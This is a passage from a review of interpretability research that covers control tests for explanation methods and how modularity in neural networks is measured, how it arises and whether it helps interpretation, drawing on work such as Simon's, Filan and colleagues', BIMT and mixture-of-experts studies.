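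The misranking probably occurs because the replacement gives the remaining parts inputs they would never receive in the intact model. In 100 selected cases of persistent misranking, restoring some of the original signals corrected the order in 96. The check is itself imperfect because it also runs each circuit with signals from other prompts. It tests whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, which a circuit could do by a different mechanism.

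Results from purpose-built systems may not carry over to other systems. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined language models deliberately trained to have a known trait and found that their apparent interpretability depends strongly on the training method. It also depends on the layer examined. In a 16-layer model, the logit lens revealed almost nothing at layer 7 but much more at layers 14 and 15.

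Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argued for testing methods of analysis on systems without a known answer. She wrote that neuroscientists rarely check whether their methods lead to correct explanations, and that artificial networks are a good place to do so because researchers have full access to them. She preferred ordinary trained networks for two reasons. Researchers who know the answer may let that knowledge guide them to it and credit the method, and tidy test systems favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already expect. In her scheme, the researcher uses the method to form a hypothesis about the network, then tests it with further experiments. This shows whether an explanation is right about what the experiments test, but not how much of the mechanism it has missed.

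### Controls

A method that produces plausible explanations for every network is no use for comparing networks. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tested for this on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers replaced the weights with random numbers with the same average and spread, then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage fitted that explanation, a test known as fuzzing.

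In the largest model, features from the trained and randomised versions scored about the same, though the gap was wider in small models. Scores fell nearly to chance when the researchers fed the trained model random noise in place of tokens, so the test can produce low scores. The randomised models may have scored well because a random network preserves much of the structure of the text it receives, which could make its features easy to describe even though the network hasn't learned them. But in trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in randomised models often responded to only one or a few. A fair comparison of two systems should therefore report each score beside the score for a randomised version of the same system.

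Another control tests whether looking inside a system helps an observer predict its behaviour on new inputs. In *Pando* (2026), automated investigators used various tools to predict a model's decisions in three scenarios. With the best tool, which uses gradients (estimates of how much each internal value affects the output), they were correct 77 to 81 per cent of the time. A baseline with only samples of the model's behaviour was correct 74 to 77 per cent of the time, and most other tools for examining the model's internals did about as well as the baseline. The margins of error are about four points, so even the best tool's lead in any one scenario is uncertain.

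Interventions test whether an explanation describes something the system uses. This matters especially for fitted tools, which might pick up information that the model doesn't use. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in activation space that most affected their fitted lens and erased them from the model one at a time. At one layer of a Pythia model, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relied largely on the same information as the model.

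### Shortcuts in automated scoring

An automated score can also be high for reasons unrelated to the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small. The passages in which a feature was active were usually 17 tokens long and centred on its strongest activation, so the middle token almost always had a mark, while in the other passages it almost never did. A rule that ignored the explanation and answered "yes" whenever the middle token had a mark reached an accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the explanations and 0.5 for chance. The runs did not record which tokens had marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. A rule that used only the number of marks, and did not depend on the least certain part of the reconstruction, still reached 0.969.

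Chen did not show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed the middle token in the few passages where it pointed to the wrong answer. The near-chance scores for random noise in the Pythia experiment also suggest that scorers don't simply get the answer from the marks, unless noise removes the shortcut too. Chen also did not find that the shortcut changed which features ranked highest, although the test covered only 49 features and one scorer. But a score of 0.838 is hard to interpret when a rule that doesn't use the explanation scores higher.

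The position shortcut is easy to remove. Chen cut new passages at random points and used a related test, in which the scorer predicts how active the feature is at each token. The best rule based on position alone had a correlation of 0.015 with the real activations. One commercial scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the correct explanations and 0.013 after Chen shuffled them between features.

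## Modularity: what it is and how it is measured

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) gives the classic argument that modules make a system easier to understand. Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, called a modular system nearly decomposable if the links between its modules are weak but not negligible. His example, from work he published with Albert Ando in 1961, is a building with perfectly insulated outside walls. Inside, well-insulated walls separate the rooms, and poorly insulated partitions divide the rooms into cubicles. At the start, the temperature varies widely between cubicles.

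A small version has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles each. Each number is the heat flow per hour between two cubicles for each degree of temperature difference.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |

The large numbers form one block for each room, and only a weak link connects the blocks. With these rates, the temperature difference between two cubicles in the same room halves about every 21 minutes, while the difference between the rooms takes about 69 hours to halve. For the first few hours, an observer can study each room as if the other did not exist. Over several days the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough. Both simplifications hold for any dynamic system that a matrix of this kind describes.

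If 100 units form ten modules of ten, an observer has only a tenth as many relations to check, and the reduction is greater in larger systems. For example, 10,000 units have 49,995,000 pairs. If they form 100 modules of 100, the observer has to check 495,000 pairs of units within modules and 4,950 pairs of modules, about a hundredth as many.

The number of combinations falls even faster. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, they can solve the dials one at a time, in about 500 attempts.

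Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, although they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. He pointed out that people might fail to notice or understand complex systems without this structure. In that case, someone who surveyed only well-understood systems would find modules everywhere, even if most systems had none.

### Scoring the wiring

Network scientists most often measure structural modularity with Q, a score due to the physicist Mark Newman. It compares the connections inside the proposed modules with the number expected if someone rewired the network at random, leaving each unit with as many connections as before. For a network with m connections,

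Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

The sum runs over the modules. L_c is the number of connections inside module c, and d_c is the number of connection ends attached to its units.

Two triangles joined by one connection have 7 connections in total and therefore 14 ends. If each triangle is treated as a group, each group has 3 internal connections and 7 ends, so Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²], or about 0.36. Moving the unit at one end of the joining connection into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six units in one group gives 0. The maximum Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two groups.

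The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much connection strength a division would sever. For k groups,

n-cut = Σ_c W_c/V_c

where W_c is the total strength of the connections leaving group c, and V_c is the total strength attached to its units, counting internal connections at both ends. The two triangles have an n-cut of 1/7 + 1/7, or 0.29, and the worse division has one of 0.7. Low values mean more modularity. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads out of the group, which is one seventh for the triangles.

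A large network has far too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one using the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. The matrix A contains the connection strengths, and D has each unit's total strength on its diagonal. If an observer assigns a number xᵢ to each unit, then

xᵀLx = Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²

with each connection counted once. The result is small when strongly connected units have similar numbers. To allow for differences in the units' total strength, the method uses the normalised Laplacian, D⁻¹L.

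The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always zero, because giving every unit the same number makes every difference zero. The second eigenvalue is also zero if the network consists of two disconnected pieces, and it is small if a weak link joins them. For the two triangles it is 0.20. The corresponding eigenvector assigns 1, 1 and 0.59 to the units of one triangle and −0.59, −1 and −1 to those of the other, so the signs identify the two groups. Making the joining edge a tenth as strong lowers the eigenvalue to 0.03. To find k groups, a program uses the first k eigenvectors as coordinates for each unit and groups the units that lie close together. These groups do not always have the lowest possible n-cut.

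### Trained networks and their shuffled copies

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) used this method to test whether ordinary training makes image classifiers modular. They ignored the signs of the weights and looked for 12 groups. They also pruned 90 per cent of the weights in the last phase of training. Any network with a few strong weights and many weak ones can be divided to some extent, so they compared each trained network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer.

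The table gives average n-cuts for some of the networks. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. The last column shows the number of trained networks that were more modular than all 50 of their shuffled copies.

| Network and training | Trained | Shuffled | More modular than all copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST, unpruned | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
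| Fully connected, MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Same, with an L1 penalty on the weights | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| Same, with dropout | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

Most of the fully connected networks were more modular than chance, and more modular than before training, when their n-cuts were between 10.2 and 10.4. But the effect is small, and these networks are far less modular than Simon's building. In the pruned networks without dropout or a penalty, about 74 per cent of a cluster's connection strength leads out of the cluster, compared with 77 per cent in the shuffled copies. With dropout, it is 70 per cent.

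The effect also depends on the architecture, the training and the number of groups the network is divided into. After pruning, the small convolutional networks were less modular than their shuffled copies, and so were the VGG networks trained without dropout. Six larger networks trained on ImageNet were all more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies, but sometimes only slightly. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.13, against 4.19 for its shuffled copies. When Filan and colleagues divided the fully connected networks into two groups instead of 12, none was significantly more modular than its copies. An earlier version of the work, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 were less modular than every one of their shuffled copies.

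Filan and colleagues then trained networks on random images with random labels. When there were too many images to memorise, the pruned networks were no more modular than their copies. When there were only 3,000 images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised them and became about as modular as networks that recognise real digits. The clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns. But random labels contain no sub-tasks, so a cluster of weights need not have a function that an observer could describe.

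The researchers also tried a task that seemed to call for separate parts. Each input contained two pictures side by side, and the answer was the last digit of the sum of their class numbers, so a network could process each picture separately before combining the results. These networks were more modular relative to their shuffled copies than networks trained on two pictures of the same class, but their n-cuts were not consistently lower.

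*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing weights into clusters harms accuracy and does not give the clusters meaningful roles. Researchers have to test a part directly to learn what it does.

### Finding parts by what they do

The most direct test of a part's function is ablation, which means removing the part and seeing which abilities the system loses. Removing almost any large group of units does some damage, so the test needs a control. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares the effects of removing clusters found by spectral clustering with the effects of removing random groups of units.

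Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected to clustering units. They compared units to wires, because two functions can use the same units but different weights. Their method searches for the weights that perform a given function. They freeze each weight wᵢ of a trained network and multiply it by a switch bᵢ, which is either 0 or 1. They then train only the switches on one sub-task, with a penalty that favours turning weights off. The resulting pattern of switches is called a weight mask, and the weights still on are the module for that sub-task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and tests whether the network keeps its other abilities.

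In one experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. The two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them, and multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. When they applied the addition mask to a feedforward network (one without loops), it tended to add even when its input specified multiplication.

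They then tested whether networks reuse a module. The task was to compute a + b and c + d, with separate input and output units for each sum. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, although one set of weights could have served both. When the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum from an LSTM, a network with loops, its accuracy fell to 2 per cent on that sum but stayed at 100 per cent on the other. In a feedforward network, the figures were 20 and 94 per cent.

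This matters for interpretability because repetition is much of what makes a modular description short. Simon noted that systems built from a few kinds of part, as proteins are from twenty amino acids, have short descriptions. Someone who has understood one of the network's two adders can't assume that the other works the same way, and may have to analyse it from scratch.

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, point out that training a mask can uncover a well-performing subnetwork even in a network with random weights. A mask may therefore create an ability instead of locating one. In their experiments, masks performed substantially better on trained networks than on random ones, which suggests that the masks found something the networks had learned in training.

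### When separate wiring produces specialised parts

*Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026) describes the modules of a typical modular system as specialised, largely autonomous and sparsely connected to each other. Béna and Goodman tested whether sparse connections between modules are enough to make them specialise.

Their 2021 network had two modules of 100 units, each fully connected internally. Each module received a picture of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if they differed. In principle, each module could recognise its own digit and send the other a single bit, for odd or even. The researchers varied p, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that the network had. For this design,

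Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

They scored how strongly each module was linked to its own digit, M_own, and to the other module's digit, M_other, and calculated

specialisation = (M_own − M_other)/(M_own + M_other)

The result is 1 for a module linked only to its own digit and 0 for one linked equally to both. They obtained the M scores in three ways: retraining a small readout to identify a digit from the module's activity, counting how many of the weights in a digit's mask lay in the module, and measuring how similar the module's activity remained when they held one digit fixed and varied the other.

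All three measures rose with Q, but the readout and activity measures rose only above 0.49, when fewer than 1 per cent of the possible connections remained. The mask measure rose earlier, though not substantially until about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, almost the value for the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) used modules of 25 units, replaced the mask measure with ablation, and found that specialisation was still weak at Q values above 0.4.

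A likely reason is that Q counts connections without measuring the information they carry. With 100 units per module, a Q of 0.49 still leaves about 100 connections in each direction between modules. These are more than enough to transmit which digit a module received, and training does not force the modules to send only one bit.

The 2025 experiments identified conditions that make specialisation more likely:

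- The two inputs vary independently. When seeing one digit already gave away much about the other, modules did not specialise.
- Resources are scarce. With separate inputs, the number of connections between modules mattered most. When both modules saw both digits, the number of units mattered most, because modules specialised once they were too small to recognise both digits alone.
- Each module has its own input, and both feed a common output. With separate outputs, one module often made all the decisions and so had to know both digits. Béna and Goodman concede that this division of labour is also a kind of specialisation, which their measures miss.

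Specialisation also changed over time. In densely linked networks, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate. When the researchers added changing noise to the pictures, specialisation kept falling, presumably because each step brought new information worth sharing. A module can therefore be specialised at one moment and not at the next, so a single score per module does not show this change.

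These networks had only two modules and easy tasks, and the exact thresholds probably won't carry over to other systems. But one counterexample is enough to show that moderately separate wiring does not guarantee separate functions. So a brain's wiring diagram can help researchers decide where to look for functional modules, but it can't establish that they exist.

A task with separable parts does not guarantee specialised units either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes networks that had to remember two independent streams of information. Their units responded to a combination of both streams (mixed selectivity) unless training also reduced the information that two groups of units shared. With that constraint, the groups specialised in function before their wiring separated.

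### Modules that no single unit shows

Q, the n-cut and most ablation tests take a list of parts as given, usually the units. A different choice of parts can change the answer. Suppose a system contains two quantities, u and v, that never affect each other. At each step, u falls to 0.9 of its value and v to 0.5. The system has two units with activations a = u + v and b = u − v. Their next values are

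a′ = 0.7a + 0.2b

b′ = 0.2a + 0.7b

The sum of the two units' activations is 2u and the difference is 2v, and these two directions in activation space do not interact. But the units themselves influence each other at every step, so the system looks entangled when judged by its units. Ablation would also suggest entanglement, because setting a to zero would disturb both u and v. Similarly, a rotation of activation space can spread each of ten modules over all 100 units. The weights between units could then look uniformly dense, and neither Q nor the n-cut would reveal the modules.

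Simon made a similar point when he wrote that recoding a description can expose regularities that were present but not obvious. But every purely linear system with symmetric connections, like the example above, has a set of directions that do not interact, whether or not they mean anything to an observer. Most networks leave less freedom to recode because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which can mix the chosen directions again. Recoding also makes the explanation longer. Specifying an arbitrary rotation of 100 dimensions takes 4,950 numbers, as many as there are pairs of units. If an observer needs all of them, the added length may cancel out what the modules save.

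*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) tests a method for finding directions that interact sparsely. It removes interactions between these directions in five networks trained from different random starting points, measures the loss of accuracy, and compares the results with those for directions from principal component analysis. In the attention layer, which moves information between positions in the input, the new directions needed fewer interactions to maintain accuracy in all five networks, which the paper calls tentative evidence. In the MLP layer, they needed fewer in only three. Both sets of directions mix many units, so the comparison does not show whether either is better than using the units themselves.

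For some behaviours, units may be good enough for finding modules. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Arora and colleagues had found small circuits. It searched for groups of units that support a common computation, without specifying the behaviours in advance, and found thousands, for tasks ranging from grammatical agreement to copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, groups of at most 128 units passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. On the other prompts, the computation may involve larger groups, modules along directions spread across many units, or no modules at all.

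## How modular structure arises and whether it helps interpretation

Living things are often modular. *Evolution of Modularity*, a LessWrong post, gives examples: pieces of a protein keep working when researchers fuse them to other proteins, and manipulating specific genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs. Simulated evolution towards a constant goal, however, usually produces networks without modules, according to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (2007). Even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that raise its fitness and blur the modules. Biologists have therefore looked for conditions that exist in nature but not in these simulations. This work matters for interpretability because people training artificial networks could create the same conditions.

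### Goals that change but share sub-goals

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that modules evolve when the goal keeps changing but each new goal combines the same sub-goals in a different way. They tested this idea, called modularly varying goals, by evolving logic circuits.

Another task from this research uses an artificial retina of eight pixels, on which certain patterns in the left or right half count as objects. The network has to report whether there are objects on both sides under one goal, and whether there is an object on at least one side under the other. Suppose a network has a unit L, whose activation is 1 if there is an object on the left and 0 otherwise, and a unit R that does the same for the right. It can achieve the first goal by answering "yes" when L + R is at least 2, and the second by lowering that threshold to 1. A network that mixes pixels from both sides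 from the start might have to change many weights to switch goals. If the goal switches often, the networks with separate parts adapt first and leave more descendants.

Simulated circuits are hard to analyse mathematically, so *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) presents a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model suggests how modules appear rapidly and why evolution can be much faster under changing goals than under a constant one, an effect seen in earlier simulations.

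But changing goals do not always produce modules. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) describes simulated gene networks with alternating targets, as in a contest between host and parasite. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the genes took part in the contest.

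It is also unclear how many natural environments change in the required way. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* notes that bacteria from changing environments tend to have more modular metabolic networks than bacteria from stable ones, but *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* (2013) questions the link. Even a real correlation would not show that changing environments cause modularity, since the two groups of bacteria may differ in other ways.

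*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* explains how modularity can evolve without fluctuating goals. The same genes have to produce different patterns of activity in different parts of a body, and modules allow a new pattern to evolve without disrupting the old ones. In simulations for *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, selection for a second pattern raised a normalised modularity score from about −0.2 to 2.5, and the increase was greater in networks with fewer connections.

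### A cost on connections

Modules might also be a by-product of keeping connections few and short. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested this explanation with the retina task. The goal was to report whether there were objects on both sides, and it stayed the same for 25,000 generations. In one condition, selection depended only on the share of correct answers over all 256 possible patterns. In the other, it also favoured networks with a smaller sum of squared connection lengths. This second criterion affected selection only 25 per cent of the time, because the researchers assumed that performance matters more. Each condition had 50 runs.

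| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| One unit solves the left half perfectly and another the right | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Correct answers, median run | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

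The last two rows come from further runs in which Clune and colleagues took networks that performed perfectly and changed the goal. They also searched for the best network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. Networks that performed perfectly existed at every level of modularity, so selecting for performance alone would not favour modular ones. But those with the lowest connection cost were highly modular. Counting connections instead of measuring their length gave similar results, while replacing the cost with a random number did not, so merely adding a second objective doesn't explain the effect.

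Even here, the wiring is not a reliable guide to function. With the connection cost, 44 per cent of runs still failed to put the left and right inputs in separate modules. The researchers also used a task with no natural parts, in which networks had to detect whether any four pixels were on. The connection cost made these networks more modular too, though less so than on the retina task. An observer who looked for a separate sub-task in each module would be looking for something the task does not contain.

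It is unclear how far the result extends beyond small networks with physical wires. Clune and colleagues suggest that extra connections might also be a disadvantage in gene networks, for example because a gene has limited room for regulatory molecules to bind, but they leave this to future work. They also mention an earlier study in which penalizing connection length made networks more modular as they learned, a result that other researchers could not reproduce with other learning algorithms. This is a reason for caution about applying the result to artificial networks, which learn by gradient descent instead of evolving. Filan and colleagues' two-picture task, described above, has separable parts, like the retina task, but ordinary training on it did not consistently make networks more modular in absolute terms.

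In *Selection Theorems* (2022), a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, CallumMcDougall and two colleagues examined which factors select for modularity in learned systems. One post lists ten experiments they wanted others to run, which suggests that much was still untested.

None of these pressures favours a system because people can understand it. A table in Salatiello's review lists 22 properties and abilities, such as robustness and energy efficiency, that researchers in four fields expect modular designs to promote, and interpretability is not among them. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether modules help an observer understand a system.

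### Training with a cost on distance

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned the connection cost into a method they call brain-inspired modular training, or BIMT. In an ordinary network, units have no position. Someone could swap two units in the same layer, along with their connections, without affecting the output, so training has no reason to place related units together. BIMT assigns each unit a position and adds a penalty to the error that training reduces:

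loss = prediction error + λ Σ d|w|

Here w is the weight of a connection, d is its length, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a connection between neighbouring layers,

d = A × (sideways distance) + y

where y is the gap between the layers. In their experiments with mathematical formulas, Liu and colleagues used A = 2 and y = 0.1. If sideways distance is a fraction of the layer's width, a connection straight to the next layer has a length of 0.1, and one that also crosses half the layer has a length of 1.1. At equal weight, the second costs 11 times as much.

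If A is zero, all connections between layers have the same length and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights, which favours sparse connections. In an example comparing the method's parts, this gave a reasonably sparse network but no modules. Setting A above zero penalizes longer connections more, but gradient descent can get stuck while some long connections remain. BIMT therefore takes the units with the largest total weights at regular intervals and swaps each one with another unit in its layer if that shortens the wiring.

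One network, trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ from four inputs, split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another network learned addition modulo 59, in which the sum starts again from 0 on reaching 59. Its diagram shows three parallel modules, and removing one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, depending on the module. Liu and colleagues compare this to a vote, in which the modules correct each other's errors. If so, explaining an answer requires understanding how the three modules combine.

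Liu and colleagues judged interpretability largely by eye, calling the networks trained with the full method the most interpretable, "at least visually". The diagrams can mislead because they include every weight but show weak ones as lines too thin to see. The researchers also removed modules, which was a more direct test, but they did not measure whether people could predict a network's behaviour better after BIMT than after ordinary training.

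All the networks were small, and most took only minutes to train on a laptop processor. BIMT reduced classification accuracy only slightly, from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent on handwritten digits. On formulas, the error rose proportionally more, by about a quarter in one case and about elevenfold in another, though it remained small in absolute terms. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* later extended the distance penalty to networks that learn by trial and error and added methods for finding out what each module does, so observers don't have to rely on the diagrams.

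*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested one possible benefit of BIMT, that it helps a program find circuits. The networks recognised handwritten digits, and the program looked for units that detect closed loops. It ran a network on an 8 and on a 3, which looks similar but has no closed loop. It then copied one unit's activation from the first run into the second and checked whether the network's output moved towards its output for the 8. The units with the greatest effect formed the circuit. Nainani also used the pair 5 and 6, and repeated the experiment with other pairs to find units that detect straight lines.

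The table compares the full method with versions without some of its parts. Mismatch is the difference between the circuit's output and the whole network's, so lower is better. Sparsity is the share of possible connections that the circuit lacks.

| Training | Mismatch, loops | Mismatch, lines | Sparsity, loops | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
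| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 penalty and swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 penalty with distance | 1.80 | 1.47 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
| Full BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

Most of the improvement in mismatch comes from the L1 penalty, which makes a network sparse without making it modular. BIMT improved on the L1 penalty for loops but barely did so for lines, where the difference is well within the margin of error. The sparsity of the circuits is also weak evidence because, as Nainani acknowledges, a network that is already sparse yields sparser circuits. The search was only about 2 per cent faster than in the ordinary network, and training with swaps took almost 1.5 times as much memory. None of these measures tests whether a person can understand the circuits.

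### Penalising connections between clusters

BIMT lets modules form wherever short connections are useful. A more direct method chooses the groups in advance and penalises the connections between them. Filan and colleagues had already found ways to make fully connected networks more modular with little loss of accuracy, but they only hoped this would make them easier to interpret. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the benefit.

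They defined the clusterability of a layer as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters)/(sum of all squared weights)

Suppose a layer has weights of 3 and 2 inside its clusters and two weights of 1 between them. Then C = (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1 + 1), or about 0.87. A value of 1 means that the clusters don't interact within the layer. Squaring the weights makes one strong connection between clusters count for more than several weak ones. In training, the researchers minimised

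loss = prediction error − λC

so raising C lowers the loss. They divided each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring units. This choice is arbitrary, but grouping the units by a clustering method first brought no lasting advantage. In a network for CIFAR-10 photographs that they trained without the extra term, even the best division into two clusters that they found had a C of only about 0.6, where a random division would have 0.5.

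Golechha and colleagues tested each cluster by turning off all the others and checking which classes the network could still recognise. They also turned off one cluster at a time. In the CIFAR-10 network trained with four clusters, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. This is good evidence of functional modularity, and the training did not specify which cluster should handle which class.

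They then measured circuit size by using a program to repeatedly remove connections that contributed nothing to recognising a given class. Circuits in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 61.25 per cent more parameters on average than those in the modular one. For handwritten digits, circuits in the ordinary network were about 38 per cent larger on average, but for two of the ten digits the difference was 10 per cent or less.

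The penalty itself may cause part of this reduction. Removing the connections between four equal clusters leaves a quarter of a layer's connections, so a circuit has fewer to include. Golechha and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained without the penalty, not with equally sparse networks that lacked modules. Since the L1 penalty alone accounted for most of the improvement in Nainani's experiment, sparsity might explain much of the difference here too. The circuits were also small in both versions of the network, making up less than about 1 per cent of it for CIFAR-10.

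The largest model Golechha and colleagues tested was GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019. They trained it further on Wikipedia text with the penalty on its MLP blocks, again with four clusters, and then checked which clusters it needed for examples it had predicted correctly. About 1 per cent of the examples depended on all four clusters, compared with about 30 per cent in a version without the penalty. They report no circuit sizes for this model, because removing connections one by one takes a lot of computation, and the experiment does not show what any cluster does.

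They report no loss of overall performance on the models and tasks they studied. For GPT-2, they measured how far they could raise the clusterability of each layer before performance suffered. The limit was well short of complete separation in many layers, and it was usually lower for weights leading out of an MLP block than for those leading in. By contrast, a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition solved the task with all its components fully clustered.

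They also make a theoretical argument about superposition. The number of directions that fit into a layer at nearly right angles grows exponentially with the number of units n, roughly as eᶜⁿ, where c depends on how close to a right angle the directions have to be. If the layer consists of four modules that can't share directions, each has room for eᶜⁿᐟ⁴. When cn is 20, an undivided layer has room for about 485 million directions, and the four modules together have room for about 600, so an observer searching for features would have far fewer candidates. But a layer may not have learned as many features as it has room for, and a difficult task may need the lost capacity. Golechha and colleagues make a related argument that modules simplify the function a network computes, and they similarly concede that modules reduce its expressive power.

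### Experts and routers

Mixture-of-experts models have modules by design. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through all the weights of every MLP block. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the block with several sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects which of them to run. *Conditional computation in neural networks* (Scardapane, Baiocchi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the router can calculate a score for each expert from the token's activations, so that the layer runs only the experts with the highest scores. Training may add random noise to the scores so that the layer sometimes runs other experts.

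Suppose there are eight experts and the router picks two for each token. If their scores are 2 and 1, one common way to combine them is to convert the scores to shares with a softmax, which gives 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is then

output = 0.73 E₃(x) + 0.27 E₇(x)

where E₃ and E₇ are the chosen experts and x is the token's vector of activations. The other six experts do not run, so an observer who wants to explain this layer's output can ignore their weights. Looking at one token at a time, this is a larger saving than any of the training penalties above guarantees, and it is exact.

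The reduction is smaller for a description of the whole model. A layer that selects two of eight experts has 28 possible pairs, so three such layers allow 21,952 routes. Recording the routes is easy, but it explains little unless the observer can say what each expert contributes and why the router selected it.

Efficiency is a major reason for building models this way, because a model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them for each token. Scardapane and colleagues also count explainability among the advantages. *Interpretability in Gated Modular Neural Networks* (2021) gives the intuitive argument that the router can learn an insightful division of the problem, leaving each expert a simpler function to learn. It also notes that research on modular architectures had focused on performance instead of interpretability. The intuitive argument depends on people being able to recognise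 the division. Training adjusts the router to reduce the error, and a division of tokens that does this need not follow topics, grammar or anything else with a short description.

Golechha and colleagues describe two methods from 2024 that deal with this problem directly. In gradient routing, the designer decides in advance which task each expert will learn, so the observer knows what an expert is for and can remove that ability selectively. This requires the designer to know how to divide the task. A model called MONET instead learns which inputs to send to which expert, aiming for each expert to respond to one kind of thing.

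Researchers can also impose experts on a model trained without them. Golechha and colleagues cite MoEfication, a method that sorts the units in a trained language model's MLP blocks into groups and runs only some groups for each input. An ordinary layer may therefore have a structure similar to an expert layer's, even though its groups aren't labeled as experts, so counting only the active parts of each layer could exaggerate the difference between them. A fair test would compare the effect of removing an expert with the effect of removing an equally large group of units from the ordinary layer.

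### Opaque modules and narrower searches

Even a perfectly separate module may be impossible to understand from the inside. Nainani considers this the biggest threat to modular training. If a penalty leaves a network with few connections, each remaining unit may have to do several jobs, which would make the modules' units polysemantic. Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has a cluster that mainly recognises ships but also helps with aeroplanes and birds. They suggest that it detects the pointed front all three share, but turning the cluster on and off can't confirm this guess. The internal patterns of their one-layer transformer closely resembled those of ordinary networks trained on modular addition, which indicates that it had learned the same algorithm. An observer would therefore still have to work out that algorithm.

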